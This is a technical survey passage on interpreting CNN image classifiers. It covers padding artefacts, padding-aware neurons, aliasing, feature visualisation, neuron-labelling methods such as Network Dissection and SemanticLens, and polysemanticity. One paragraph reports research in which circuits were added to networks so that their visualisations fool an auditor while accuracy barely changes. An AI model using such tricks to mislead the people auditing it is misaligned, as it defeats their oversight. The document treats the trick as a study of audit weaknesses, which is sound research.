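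Other architectures need different input sizes. VGG16 halves its maps by taking the maximum of each 2×2 block without padding, so the condition becomes i = 2o. A 224×224 input meets this condition, but with a 225×225 input the first of these layers drops a row and a column of the map.

In a ResNet trained at 224 pixels, the kernels in layers that halve the resolution cover padding zeros more often on their top and left sides than on their bottom and right, and training adapts the weights to this. To show this, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the 3×3 patches entering each layer of ResNet-50 over all positions, channels and images, and compared the result with the layer's average kernel. A few hundred images give a good approximation of the average patch. At 224 pixels, the clearly lopsided patches were at the inputs of the three 3×3 layers with a stride of 2 and of layers next to them, and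 the average kernels of the stride-2 layers were similarly lopsided. At 225 pixels, the asymmetry disappeared from both the patches and the kernels. One layer had a lopsided average kernel without a lopsided patch at 224 pixels, but its kernel also became symmetric at 225.

Some lopsided kernels reflect the training data and are not artefacts. A network trained on handwriting, for example, may favour vertical strokes because the characters contain so many. Comparing average patches also helps to distinguish these kernels from artefacts. So does retraining with a different image size or padding method, because an asymmetry that comes from the data should remain.

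Alsallakh and colleagues trained five ImageNet classifiers at both image sizes to measure the effect on accuracy. They made the larger images by adding one row and one column of a constant value on randomly chosen sides, which added no information.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy at 224×224 | ImageNet accuracy at 225×225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
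| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains are small. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 180 more of the 50,000 validation images, and the results include no repeated training runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance. However, all five networks improved, which would happen only once in 32 times if each difference were equally likely to go either way. These networks were trained at the new size. Feeding 225-pixel images to an existing network uses the padding evenly but does not change its lopsided kernels.

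### Filters that detect the padding

Some filters respond to the padding itself. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call them padding-aware neurons (PANs) and find them by comparing activations at the border with those in the centre. They run a batch of ordinary photographs through the network and sort each filter's activations into five groups: the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and everything else. Then they compare each border group with the centre using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

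D = max |F_border(x) − F_centre(x)|

F(x) is the share of a group's activations that are no greater than x, and D is the largest gap between the two groups' shares at any x. D ranges from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that do not overlap.

A high D is not enough to identify a PAN. The boundary between picture and padding is an edge that runs along the whole border, while most of the centre contains no edge, so any detector of horizontal edges will have unusual activations in the top row. To exclude such filters, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues repeat the comparison using only the highest centre activations, as many as there are in the border group, and then only the lowest. Suppose that 90% of a filter's top-row activations exceed 2, but only 10% of its centre activations do. D is then at least 0.8. If 85% of the highest centre activations also exceed 2, and no other threshold separates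 the groups more, D falls to 0.05 when only those activations are used, and the filter is an ordinary edge detector. A PAN must score above 0.5 in both comparisons. One ResNet-50 filter scored 0.53 in the first and 0 in the second, so it did not count as a PAN.

This test identifies 81 PANs in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7% of the filters examined), and 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7%). The counts depend heavily on the threshold; lowering it to 0.4 raises ResNet-50's total to 193. About three quarters of the PANs detect a single border, most often the bottom one.

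They are also unevenly distributed. In ResNet-50, 60 of the 81 are in four layers, each the first 3×3 layer with a stride of 1 after the maps have shrunk. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that information about the border fades as it mixes with other activations, so the network has to detect the border again periodically. However, nearly half of the 81 are in the last group of layers, where the maps are smallest and the test is least reliable. The test also misses filters that get the border's position from an earlier layer instead of from the padding. One filter in ResNet-50 responds along the second row from the top, where its 3×3 kernel does not reach the padding, so an earlier layer must have supplied the position.

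To test whether the network uses its PANs, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed the padding of those 81 filters from zeros to reflected activations, without retraining. As a control, they did the same to 81 randomly chosen filters from the same layers. Altering the PANs raised the total probability that the network gave to "cheetah" over the validation set by 10% and lowered the total for "drum" by 9%. The totals for more than 200 of the 1,000 classes changed by over 5%. The control had far less effect. The network therefore uses the padding as evidence, but the padding rarely decides the label. Of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 received a different label.

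PANs may also be a weak point in safety-critical systems, because a single row of zeros inside an image can trigger them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend adding rows and columns of zeros at random during training.

### Aliasing, checkerboards and banding

Strides make activations depend on position even far from the border. For example, if a layer keeps every second value of a row of fine stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it outputs 1, 1, 1. If the stripes move by one pixel, it outputs 0, 0, 0. This is the aliasing that Zeiler and Fergus noticed in AlexNet. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), citing earlier work, distinguishes two sources of such inconsistency. One is detail too fine for the sampling grid, and the other is that the grid samples a shifted image at different points.

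This fault appears in a score map as a regular ripple. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trained simple networks on handwritten digits. The networks had pooling layers, which reduce each block of a map to one value. With blocks two pixels wide, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and fell in between. With blocks three or four pixels wide, the peaks moved to multiples of 3 or 4, respectively.

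In VGG16, they found a larger source of position dependence in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. These layers have separate weights for every position in the last feature map, so they can treat the same feature differently in different places. On 160 ImageNet classes, shifting the images by up to 50 pixels lowered accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Replacing these layers with one that first averages each feature map over all positions reduced the drop to 6 points. ResNet-50 already averages this way, but that cannot remove the ripple because the values have changed before they are averaged.

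Blurring the maps before reducing them removes some of the fine detail that causes aliasing. According to *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), this lessens the problem but doesn't solve it. Adaptive polyphase sampling compares all the possible grids and keeps the one with the largest overall activation. For the stripes, the two grids contain 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, and the method keeps the 1s wherever the stripes start.

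Checkerboard patterns arise when kernels overlap unevenly. At a stride of 2, three-pixel kernels cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so odd-numbered pixels are covered twice and even-numbered ones once. In two dimensions, a pixel can be covered four times, twice or once. Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight in the network to 1 and count the paths from each input pixel to the output, which produces a checkerboard in ResNet-50. The same count shows that zero padding gives pixels near the border fewer paths than those in the middle, while mirror padding that includes the edge pixels gives all pixels the same number. The count depends only on the architecture, however, and the trained weights may strengthen or offset the pattern.

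Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in pictures of the filters in a network's last convolutional layer. Earlier researchers traced it to the next step in the network, which averages this layer's output over all positions. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that the bands in ResNet-50 resemble the difference in brightness between the top and bottom of the average ImageNet photograph, so the training images probably contribute too.

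### Tasks for which position dependence is useful

The strongest case that zero padding gives networks information about position comes from Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They froze trained networks and added a single convolutional layer, without padding, that had to predict how far to the right each pixel lay, whatever the photograph showed. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 using VGG16's feature maps, 0.93 using those of a 152-layer ResNet, and about 0.01 using the raw photographs. They then trained small networks with different kinds of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular padding, which copies values from the opposite side of the map, and 0.21 with reflection.

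The results show that the maps contain position information, but not that it helps. To test whether it helps, Islam and colleagues compared padding methods on two kinds of task. One was labelling every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The other was recognising textures, scored by accuracy.

| Task and network | Zero padding | Reflect padding | No padding |
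|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, whole image (DeepLabv3) | 74.0% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Cityscapes, outermost 5% of the image (DeepLabv3) | 72.6% | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| GTOS-Mobile textures (ResNet-50) | 81.7% | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| Describable Textures Dataset (ResNet-50) | 70.6% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Islam and colleagues attribute the street-scene results to position information, which makes sense for a camera mounted on a car because the road is nearly always at the bottom of the picture. But reflect padding, which conveys far less about position, scored only 0.1 points lower than zero padding over the whole image. Most of the 4.9-point advantage over no padding must therefore come from having some padding at all, and the extra benefit of zeros is mainly at the border. For textures, which look much the same anywhere in a picture, reflect padding was better on both datasets.

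Position dependence is also useful in a more recent drone planner, described in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (August 2026). Each cell of a feature map corresponds to a different direction of flight, so the network needs information about which cell it is processing. The designers provided this by expressing each cell's input and output relative to its own direction. Removing that step made no noticeable difference. They attribute this to zero padding, which already provides information about each cell's position.

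Position dependence is therefore reasonable when the framing is fixed, as in retinal scans or footage from a stationary security camera, but it is a defect for traffic lights, textures and most photographs of objects. Even with fixed framing, a blind band is a defect if something important can appear in it.

Where position dependence is a defect, replacing the zero padding is often worthwhile. *AdaSpot* (Xarles, Escalera and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact moment of events in sports videos. A convolutional network processes each frame at low resolution, and the system then enlarges the region with the strongest activations. Zero padding weakened the activations near the border, which pulled this region towards the centre. Padding with values from the feature map itself raised mean average precision from 72.2% to 73.3% on tennis and from 51.0% to 53.0% on football. Repeated training runs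 of the improved version varied by about half a point, so the gain on football is more convincing.

The best replacement depends on the task. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared several padding methods, including one that extrapolates values beyond the border, in a network that sharpens images. The network learned to compensate for the error at the border to about the same degree with every method, even zeros. Zeros gave a slightly higher error overall, perhaps because compensating for them takes up more of the network's capacity. Cropping the edges of the output evened out the differences between methods, and is a simple remedy when the input can extend beyond the area of interest.

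Copying the nearest value can fail as well. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) found that both zeros and copied values caused errors at the boundary in a convolutional simulator of the Earth's mantle. As the simulation ran, these errors grew into bubbles of hot material that rose quickly and destabilised it. Training separate filters for the edges and corners solved the problem.

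## Describing what each unit responds to

A unit can pass checks of its weights and border behaviour and still be a poor detector, for example because it responds to grass instead of the animals standing on it. Discovering this requires real images, and the usual procedure is to find those that activate the unit most, describe them in a word or phrase, and test whether that description predicts the unit's activations on other images.

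### Concept examples

A unit's concept examples are often the 20 to 50 highest-ranking images from a probing set, the images the examiner runs through the network.

A convolutional unit produces a grid of activations for each image, so ranking images by the unit's response requires reducing each grid to one number, usually its maximum or mean. The choice can change which images rank highest. Suppose one image's 7×7 feature map has a single activation of 49 and zeros elsewhere, while a second image's map has a 2 at all 49 positions. The first image ranks higher by the maximum (49 against 2), and the second ranks higher by the mean (2 against 1). The maximum favours small, distinct patterns, while the mean favours textures and scenes that fill the picture.

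Whole photographs include much that is irrelevant to the unit. A unit that detects eyes and one that detects noses have nearly the same top images, because most faces have both. Dreyer and colleagues therefore crop each image with Concept Relevance Propagation, a method that works backwards from the unit's activation and gives every pixel an attribution. They cut away the parts with less than 1% of the highest attribution. A simpler method enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps the area where it is strongest. Either crop can remove context that the unit depends on. For example, a reader who sees only a bird in the patch can't tell that the unit ignores birds on the ground.

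Concept examples also leave out weaker activations. Thirty images are only 0.06% of ImageNet's validation set. Dreyer and colleagues examined a skin-lesion network with 2,533 test images and found that the 20th-ranked image produced, on average, more than 40% of a unit's highest activation. The examples therefore show little about what a unit responds to at a tenth or a fifth of its maximum.

The choice of probing set also determines which concepts one can find, because the pattern that activates a unit most strongly cannot appear among its examples if no image contains it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a method for splitting mixed units, makes this point and adds that collecting more examples brings in weaker activations and possibly more concepts. It ranks positions in the feature map instead of whole images, so one photograph can supply several examples. As a safeguard,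 one can repeat the procedure with a second probing set and add some images from the middle of the ranking, which takes little extra work.

### Synthesised images

Feature visualisation creates an image that activates the unit very strongly, instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times, with additional constraints that keep the result from looking like noise. The synthesised image should contain only what causes the activation, whereas a photograph of a dog may also contain a collar and a lawn.

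In practice, natural images are more informative than synthesised ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with natural references. The task may favour natural references because they resemble the images being judged. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a task closer to the supposed strength of visualisations, asking which of two altered versions of an image activates a unit more. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the visualisations still gave no better insight than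 ordinary images from the dataset.

Visualisations can also be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older CNN. One unit in the circuit distinguishes photographs from the images produced during feature visualisation, which is easy because those images never look natural. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut detector when the input is a synthesised image. The resulting unit acts as a feather detector on every ordinary photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they altered the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

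A second trick needs no such classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters to ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activations exceed the natural range. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change. An auditor therefore cannot rely on visualisations of a network that someone else supplied.

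Few people examining their own network need to worry about sabotage, but visualisations can also mislead, less severely, in an unaltered network. Geirhos and colleagues created visualisations for the last layer of the ordinary Inception-V1, where each unit is known to stand for one class. They then compared the activations that each class's visualisation caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the results so that 1 matched the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. The comparison covers one method and one network, but it is simple enough to repeat on others.

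Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. If a unit's activations range from 0 to 10, and an image that produces each extreme is known, then guessing 5 for any other image is wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two known images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct guess about whether a new activation is closer to 0 or to 10. This is a worst-case result, so typical units may be more predictable. It applies equally to photographs, because the argument depends only on knowing where the activation peaks. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside images from the dataset.

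### Labels from annotated regions

Two people looking at the same examples might describe a unit differently. *Network Dissection* (2017) avoids this by calculating the label. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, objects and other concepts. The method has four steps:

1. For each unit, find the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
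2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotations and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and annotated by the number that are either. This ratio, counted over the whole image set, is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU.

A unit counts as a detector for its concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) explains.

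For example, 1,000 images of 100×100 pixels contain 10 million pixels, of which a unit marks about 50,000. Suppose that dogs cover 200,000 pixels and that 40,000 of the marked pixels lie on dogs. Then

IoU = 40,000 / (50,000 + 200,000 − 40,000) = 0.19

This is well above the threshold of 0.04, but an overlap of only 9,620 pixels would also be enough. The unit could therefore count as a dog detector even if about four fifths of its strongest activations were outside the dogs. That overlap is nearly ten times what chance would produce, so the label would be informative, but it would describe the unit poorly.

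The fixed threshold also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. Because a unit marks only 0.5% of the pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them cannot reach 0.04, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. In a set of landscapes, a perfect sky detector might therefore get no label. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit also scores badly if its concept is absent from Broden. A low score is thus weak evidence of a flaw. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even a high score does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept, which only an intervention such as ablation can test.

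Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method in 2020 to combinations of concepts such as "cat OR dog". In the example above, suppose the other 10,000 marked pixels all lie on violins, which cover 15,000 pixels. "Dog OR violin" then has an IoU of 50,000 / 215,000, or 0.23, and replaces "dog" as the best description. Testing every combination would take too long, since the 1,344 Broden labels that Dreyer and colleagues used form about 400 million sets of three. The search therefore keeps only the best few descriptions at each length and extends each by one concept, as *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes. It can miss a good combination whose parts score badly alone.

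These combinations still describe only the top 0.5% of activations. A later method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a unit's activations into five ranges and finds a combination for each. Another, INVERT, needs a label for each image instead of marked regions. It looks for the class or combination of classes that best separates the images by how strongly they activate the unit.

### Labels from vision-language models

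Models such as CLIP can supply the annotations. CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, uses CLIP to score how well each candidate label fits each probing image, then chooses the label whose scores best match the unit's activations across those images. Changing the vocabulary requires only a new list of words, so the method suits networks whose concepts are missing from Broden.

CLIP-Dissect can still choose only from its list, but other methods write free-form descriptions. MILAN trains a small network to describe a unit's top images, and Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models for this. MAIA is an agent that can also generate or edit images to test hypotheses about a unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), MAIA cost about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50 and gave no description for about ten of them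 on the first attempt. At that price, one layer of 2,048 units would cost around $1,300.

Most of these methods rely on the images that activate a unit most strongly, but two also use images that activate it less. FALCON compares the top images with similar-looking images that barely activate the unit, which helps rule out shared backgrounds as the explanation. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the whole range of activations.

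### SemanticLens

In SemanticLens, a unit's semantic embedding is the average of the vectors F(x) that CLIP or a similar model assigns to its n cropped examples:

θ = (F(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)) / n

Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that appear in only a few patches. Dreyer and colleagues compare embeddings by their cosine similarity s, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

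To search for a concept, they embed a text such as "an image of a close up of bioluminescence" as a vector t. They also embed the same phrase without the concept, giving a baseline vector t₀. The alignment of a unit with the concept is

a = s(θ, t) − s(θ, t₀)

Subtracting the baseline is necessary because some units are similar to any text about photographs. Suppose one unit has a similarity of 0.27 to the text and 0.25 to the baseline, while a second has 0.25 and 0.19. The second unit is the better match because its alignment is 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the first, even though its raw similarity is lower.

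To label units, researchers repeat this calculation for a list of concepts and give each unit the concept with the highest alignment. Units whose highest alignment is below a cut-off stay unlabelled. One analysis used a cut-off of 0.025, which would leave the first unit above without a label. For ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 with longer training, Dreyer and colleagues matched 146 of the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer to "dog". They found no unit for Angus or Hereford cattle, and suggest that more training data could fill such gaps. A missing match does not prove that the network lacks the concept, since several units might encode it jointly. The same kind of search can also find units that respond to watermarks and other misleading cues.

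To compare labelling methods, Dreyer and colleagues had an image generator produce 40 pictures for each label and measured the unit's average activation on them. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the unit more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. The scores below are averages over 200 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50v2.

| Source of the labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
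|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Broden, 1,344 concepts | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Paco, 531 objects, parts and attributes | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

No method is best throughout. SemanticLens does well on Paco, perhaps because cropping helps with small object parts, but with Broden labels on VGG13 it scored only 0.39, against 0.54 for CLIP-Dissect. The vocabulary affects the scores at least as much as the method does. In the first block of ResNet50v2, SemanticLens scored 0.53, barely better than the 0.51 for random Broden labels. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the available concepts do not suit such early layers.

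Some units have no clear description under any vocabulary. SemanticLens estimates this with a clarity measure, the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's examples:

clarity = Σ s(F(xᵢ), F(xⱼ)) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different examples. Take three examples, two with identical vectors and a third unrelated to both. Two of the six ordered pairs have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, so clarity is 0.33. With 30 examples, 15 of one concept and 15 of an unrelated one, it would be 0.48. But 30 examples that all resembled each other moderately, with a similarity of 0.48, would give the same result. Low clarity can therefore mean a mixed unit, an abstract concept or distracting backgrounds, and a separate polysemanticity measure is necessary to identify the first.

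Clarity also depends on how the network was trained. ResNet50v2, which was trained for far more passes through the data, has clearer units than the standard ResNet-50. But when Dreyer and colleagues trained smaller networks on a small part of ImageNet, longer training made the units less clear. They suggest the networks may have memorised the few images.

Over 218 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, took part in 15-minute sessions to check the measures against human judgement. In one study, participants saw three groups of patches, two from the same unit and one from another, and had to find the odd one out and rate its similarity to the others. In another, they rated the clarity of groups of patches and chose the clearer of two. In a third, they judged how many themes a group contained. The correlations between the computed measures and the participants' judgements were above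 0.74. Participants found the odd group in 85.6% of cases, while comparing the embeddings found it in over 97%.

These figures come from 218 of the 306 results, because Dreyer and colleagues excluded participants who did poorly on questions with known answers. In the similarity study, which lost 49 of its 108 results, they also excluded people whose confidence rose when the groups looked more alike. This rule favours people who answered as expected, so it may have raised the correlations somewhat. All the units came from late layers of ResNets, and participants saw only the patches. The studies therefore support using the measures in place of human judgement of a set of patches, but they do not test whether the patches represent the unit's behaviour.

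### Testing a description against the whole image set

A description such as "dog" implies that the unit will activate on images with dogs and not on others. The direct test is to mark which images in the probing set contain dogs and compare the marks with the unit's activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that most published evaluations are versions of this test, but that many use a measure that cannot detect common errors.

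In one example, a unit that detects pets receives six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that match the description. Precision is the share of matching images that activate the unit. IoU is the number of images that both match the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The table also gives the correlation, which is calculated from the same data.

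| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too general, and precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too specific. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the description fits every image and so predicts no differences between them. The formula is

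ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

where aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the image matches the description and 0 if it does not, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over all N images. Unlike the other three measures, it uses the strength of every activation, so it needs no threshold.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures detect such errors by damaging accurate descriptions in two ways. They either deleted half of the matching marks at random, which imitates a description that is too specific, or added as many false ones, which imitates one that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when they added false marks. This is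 a serious problem because the most common evaluation, in which people look at a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits, measures only recall.

Many of the other failures involve rare concepts. Suppose that a unit activates on 50 of 50,000 images and that its description fits those 50 and 50 more. The description is twice as broad as it should be. This error only lowers its accuracy in predicting activation to 99.9%, but it lowers its IoU to 0.5.

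Tests on generated images show whether the described concept activates the unit, but not what else does, so they favour descriptions that are too specific, which is the opposite of recall's weakness. The labelling scores for SemanticLens and its competitors have this limitation. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on different images from those used to write it.

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) generate and test descriptions of what neurons respond to, using computer models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Their system captions images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then forms a hypothesis about the difference. It then generates new images to test the hypothesis on the model. They report that short descriptions capture what most of the neurons respond to. The same procedure could be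 applied to the units of an image classifier, but these results do not show how well it would work there.

Cost is the main obstacle to testing descriptions with people. Having three people check one description against every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by showing two raters 90 images per description. They used the unit's activations and an automatic estimate of which images match the description to choose mostly images that would strongly affect the correlation. They then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so the calculation also allows for their errors.

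The table gives average correlations for units in the last block of ResNet-50. The automatic test used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to decide which images matched. The crowd study covered 100 units and the five methods that had seemed most promising.

| Method | Automatic test | Crowd study |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.19 | 0.13 |
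| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.09 | not tested |

Linear Explanations came first in both tests, but its lead is less certain than it appears from the automatic scores. It chose its descriptions using SigLIP, which also scored the automatic test, and this may have helped it. In the crowd study, it led Describe-and-Dissect by 0.02, not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages. Members of the research team had also developed three of the five methods. Network Dissection probably scored low because Broden lacks animal species, which matter in the late layers of an ImageNet classifier. It might do better on earlier layers.

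For anyone looking for flaws, the more important result is that all the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.18 means that the description accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors explain part of this, but the automatic test also gave low values. A one-word label can therefore suggest that a unit is worth examining, but it doesn't reliably describe what the unit does. Longer descriptions fit better. When Linear Explanations used ImageNet's class labels, its automatic score rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. Adding terms inevitably improves the fit somewhat, but the increase is also what one would expect if many units respond to several different things.

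## Detecting units that respond to unrelated patterns

One unit in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Labelling it "clock" would miss its response to cauliflowers. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in 1981 Hinton discussed units that respond to several features, and in 2016 Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons. "Polysemantic" is a narrower term because the patterns must also be unrelated, so a unit that responds to many breeds of dog is not polysemantic.

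### Why units mix patterns

One reason a unit may respond to unrelated patterns is that a concept can correspond to a direction in the layer's activation space instead of a single unit. A direction is a fixed combination of activations across several units at one position. Suppose that a layer has two units. One concept produces activations of 0.8 and 0.6 before the ReLU, and another produces −0.6 and 0.8. The second unit responds strongly to both concepts, but they can still be distinguished because the pre-ReLU sum 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 is 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second.

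The ReLU discourages this arrangement because it acts on each unit separately, which favors aligning concepts with units during training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and note that it encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it. In their SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why vision transformers, which often have no ReLUs, have less interpretable units than ResNets.

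A layer may also store more concepts than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

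In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while the others have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, each of its neighbours appears to be present at 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes these false signals but also reduces the true one to 0.69. The method fails when features 1 and 3 occur together:

| Features present | Signal for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU |
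|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the only feature that survives is one that was absent. But if each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, any two occur together only 1% of the time. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear in the same image, such as clocks and cauliflowers.

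Two units cannot give each of five directions its own unit, so some mixing is inevitable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to make the same point for any layer with more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with 2,048 units could hold many more than 2,048 concepts with little interference between any two.

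*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies superposition through the capacity of a feature, which is the fraction of a dimension that the layer devotes to it. For a feature with direction wᵢ, the capacity is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum covers all features, including i itself. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and the five capacities add up to the two available dimensions. In the earlier example with two concepts and two units, each concept has a capacity of 1, so the mixed unit there does not involve superposition. The calculation requires the directions of all features, which are usually unknown in a trained image classifier.

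Mixing can also arise by chance, even in a layer with plenty of units. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows with theory and experiments that random starting weights may favour the same unit for two features, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. If each of 100 concepts started at a random unit among 2,048, an average of 2.4 pairs would share a unit. A shared unit does little harm if its two concepts never occur together, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

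Dreyer and colleagues found some evidence that superposition contributes to mixing. They trained networks on a small part of ImageNet, either to distinguish animals from objects or to identify the exact class. Identifying the exact class, the harder task, generally produced more mixed units, as expected if the same number of units must store more concepts. They also found that penalising large activations during training reduced mixing in almost all cases, whereas Lecomte et al. list regularisation, which includes such penalties, among the causes of accidental mixing. Results from one setting may therefore not carry over to another. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The detection methods below can find mixed units but do not show why they are mixed.

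### The polysemanticity score

SemanticLens looks for separate groups among a unit's concept examples. It uses a standard clustering method to divide their embeddings into two groups, and adds up the vectors in each group. With more groups, the polysemanticity score would be one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of sums. With two groups there is only one pair, so

polysemanticity = 1 − s(Σ v in group 1, Σ v in group 2)

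where s is the cosine similarity. If the two sums have a cosine of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

The score distinguishes two kinds of unit that both have a clarity of 0.48. The first has 15 examples of one concept and 15 of an unrelated one, so the two sums have a cosine of 0 and the score is 1. In the second, every pair of the 30 examples has a similarity of 0.48. Any division into two groups of 15 then gives sums with a cosine of 108 / 115.8, or 0.93, so the score is only 0.07. In a user study, the score was better than clarity at matching people's judgements of whether a set of patches had several themes.

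A high score does not show how much of a unit's behaviour is mixed, because the cosine does not depend on group size. Twenty-nine examples of dogs and one of a violin can score as high as fifteen of each, and the violin may be there by accident. The group sizes and the examples are therefore worth checking before calling a unit mixed.

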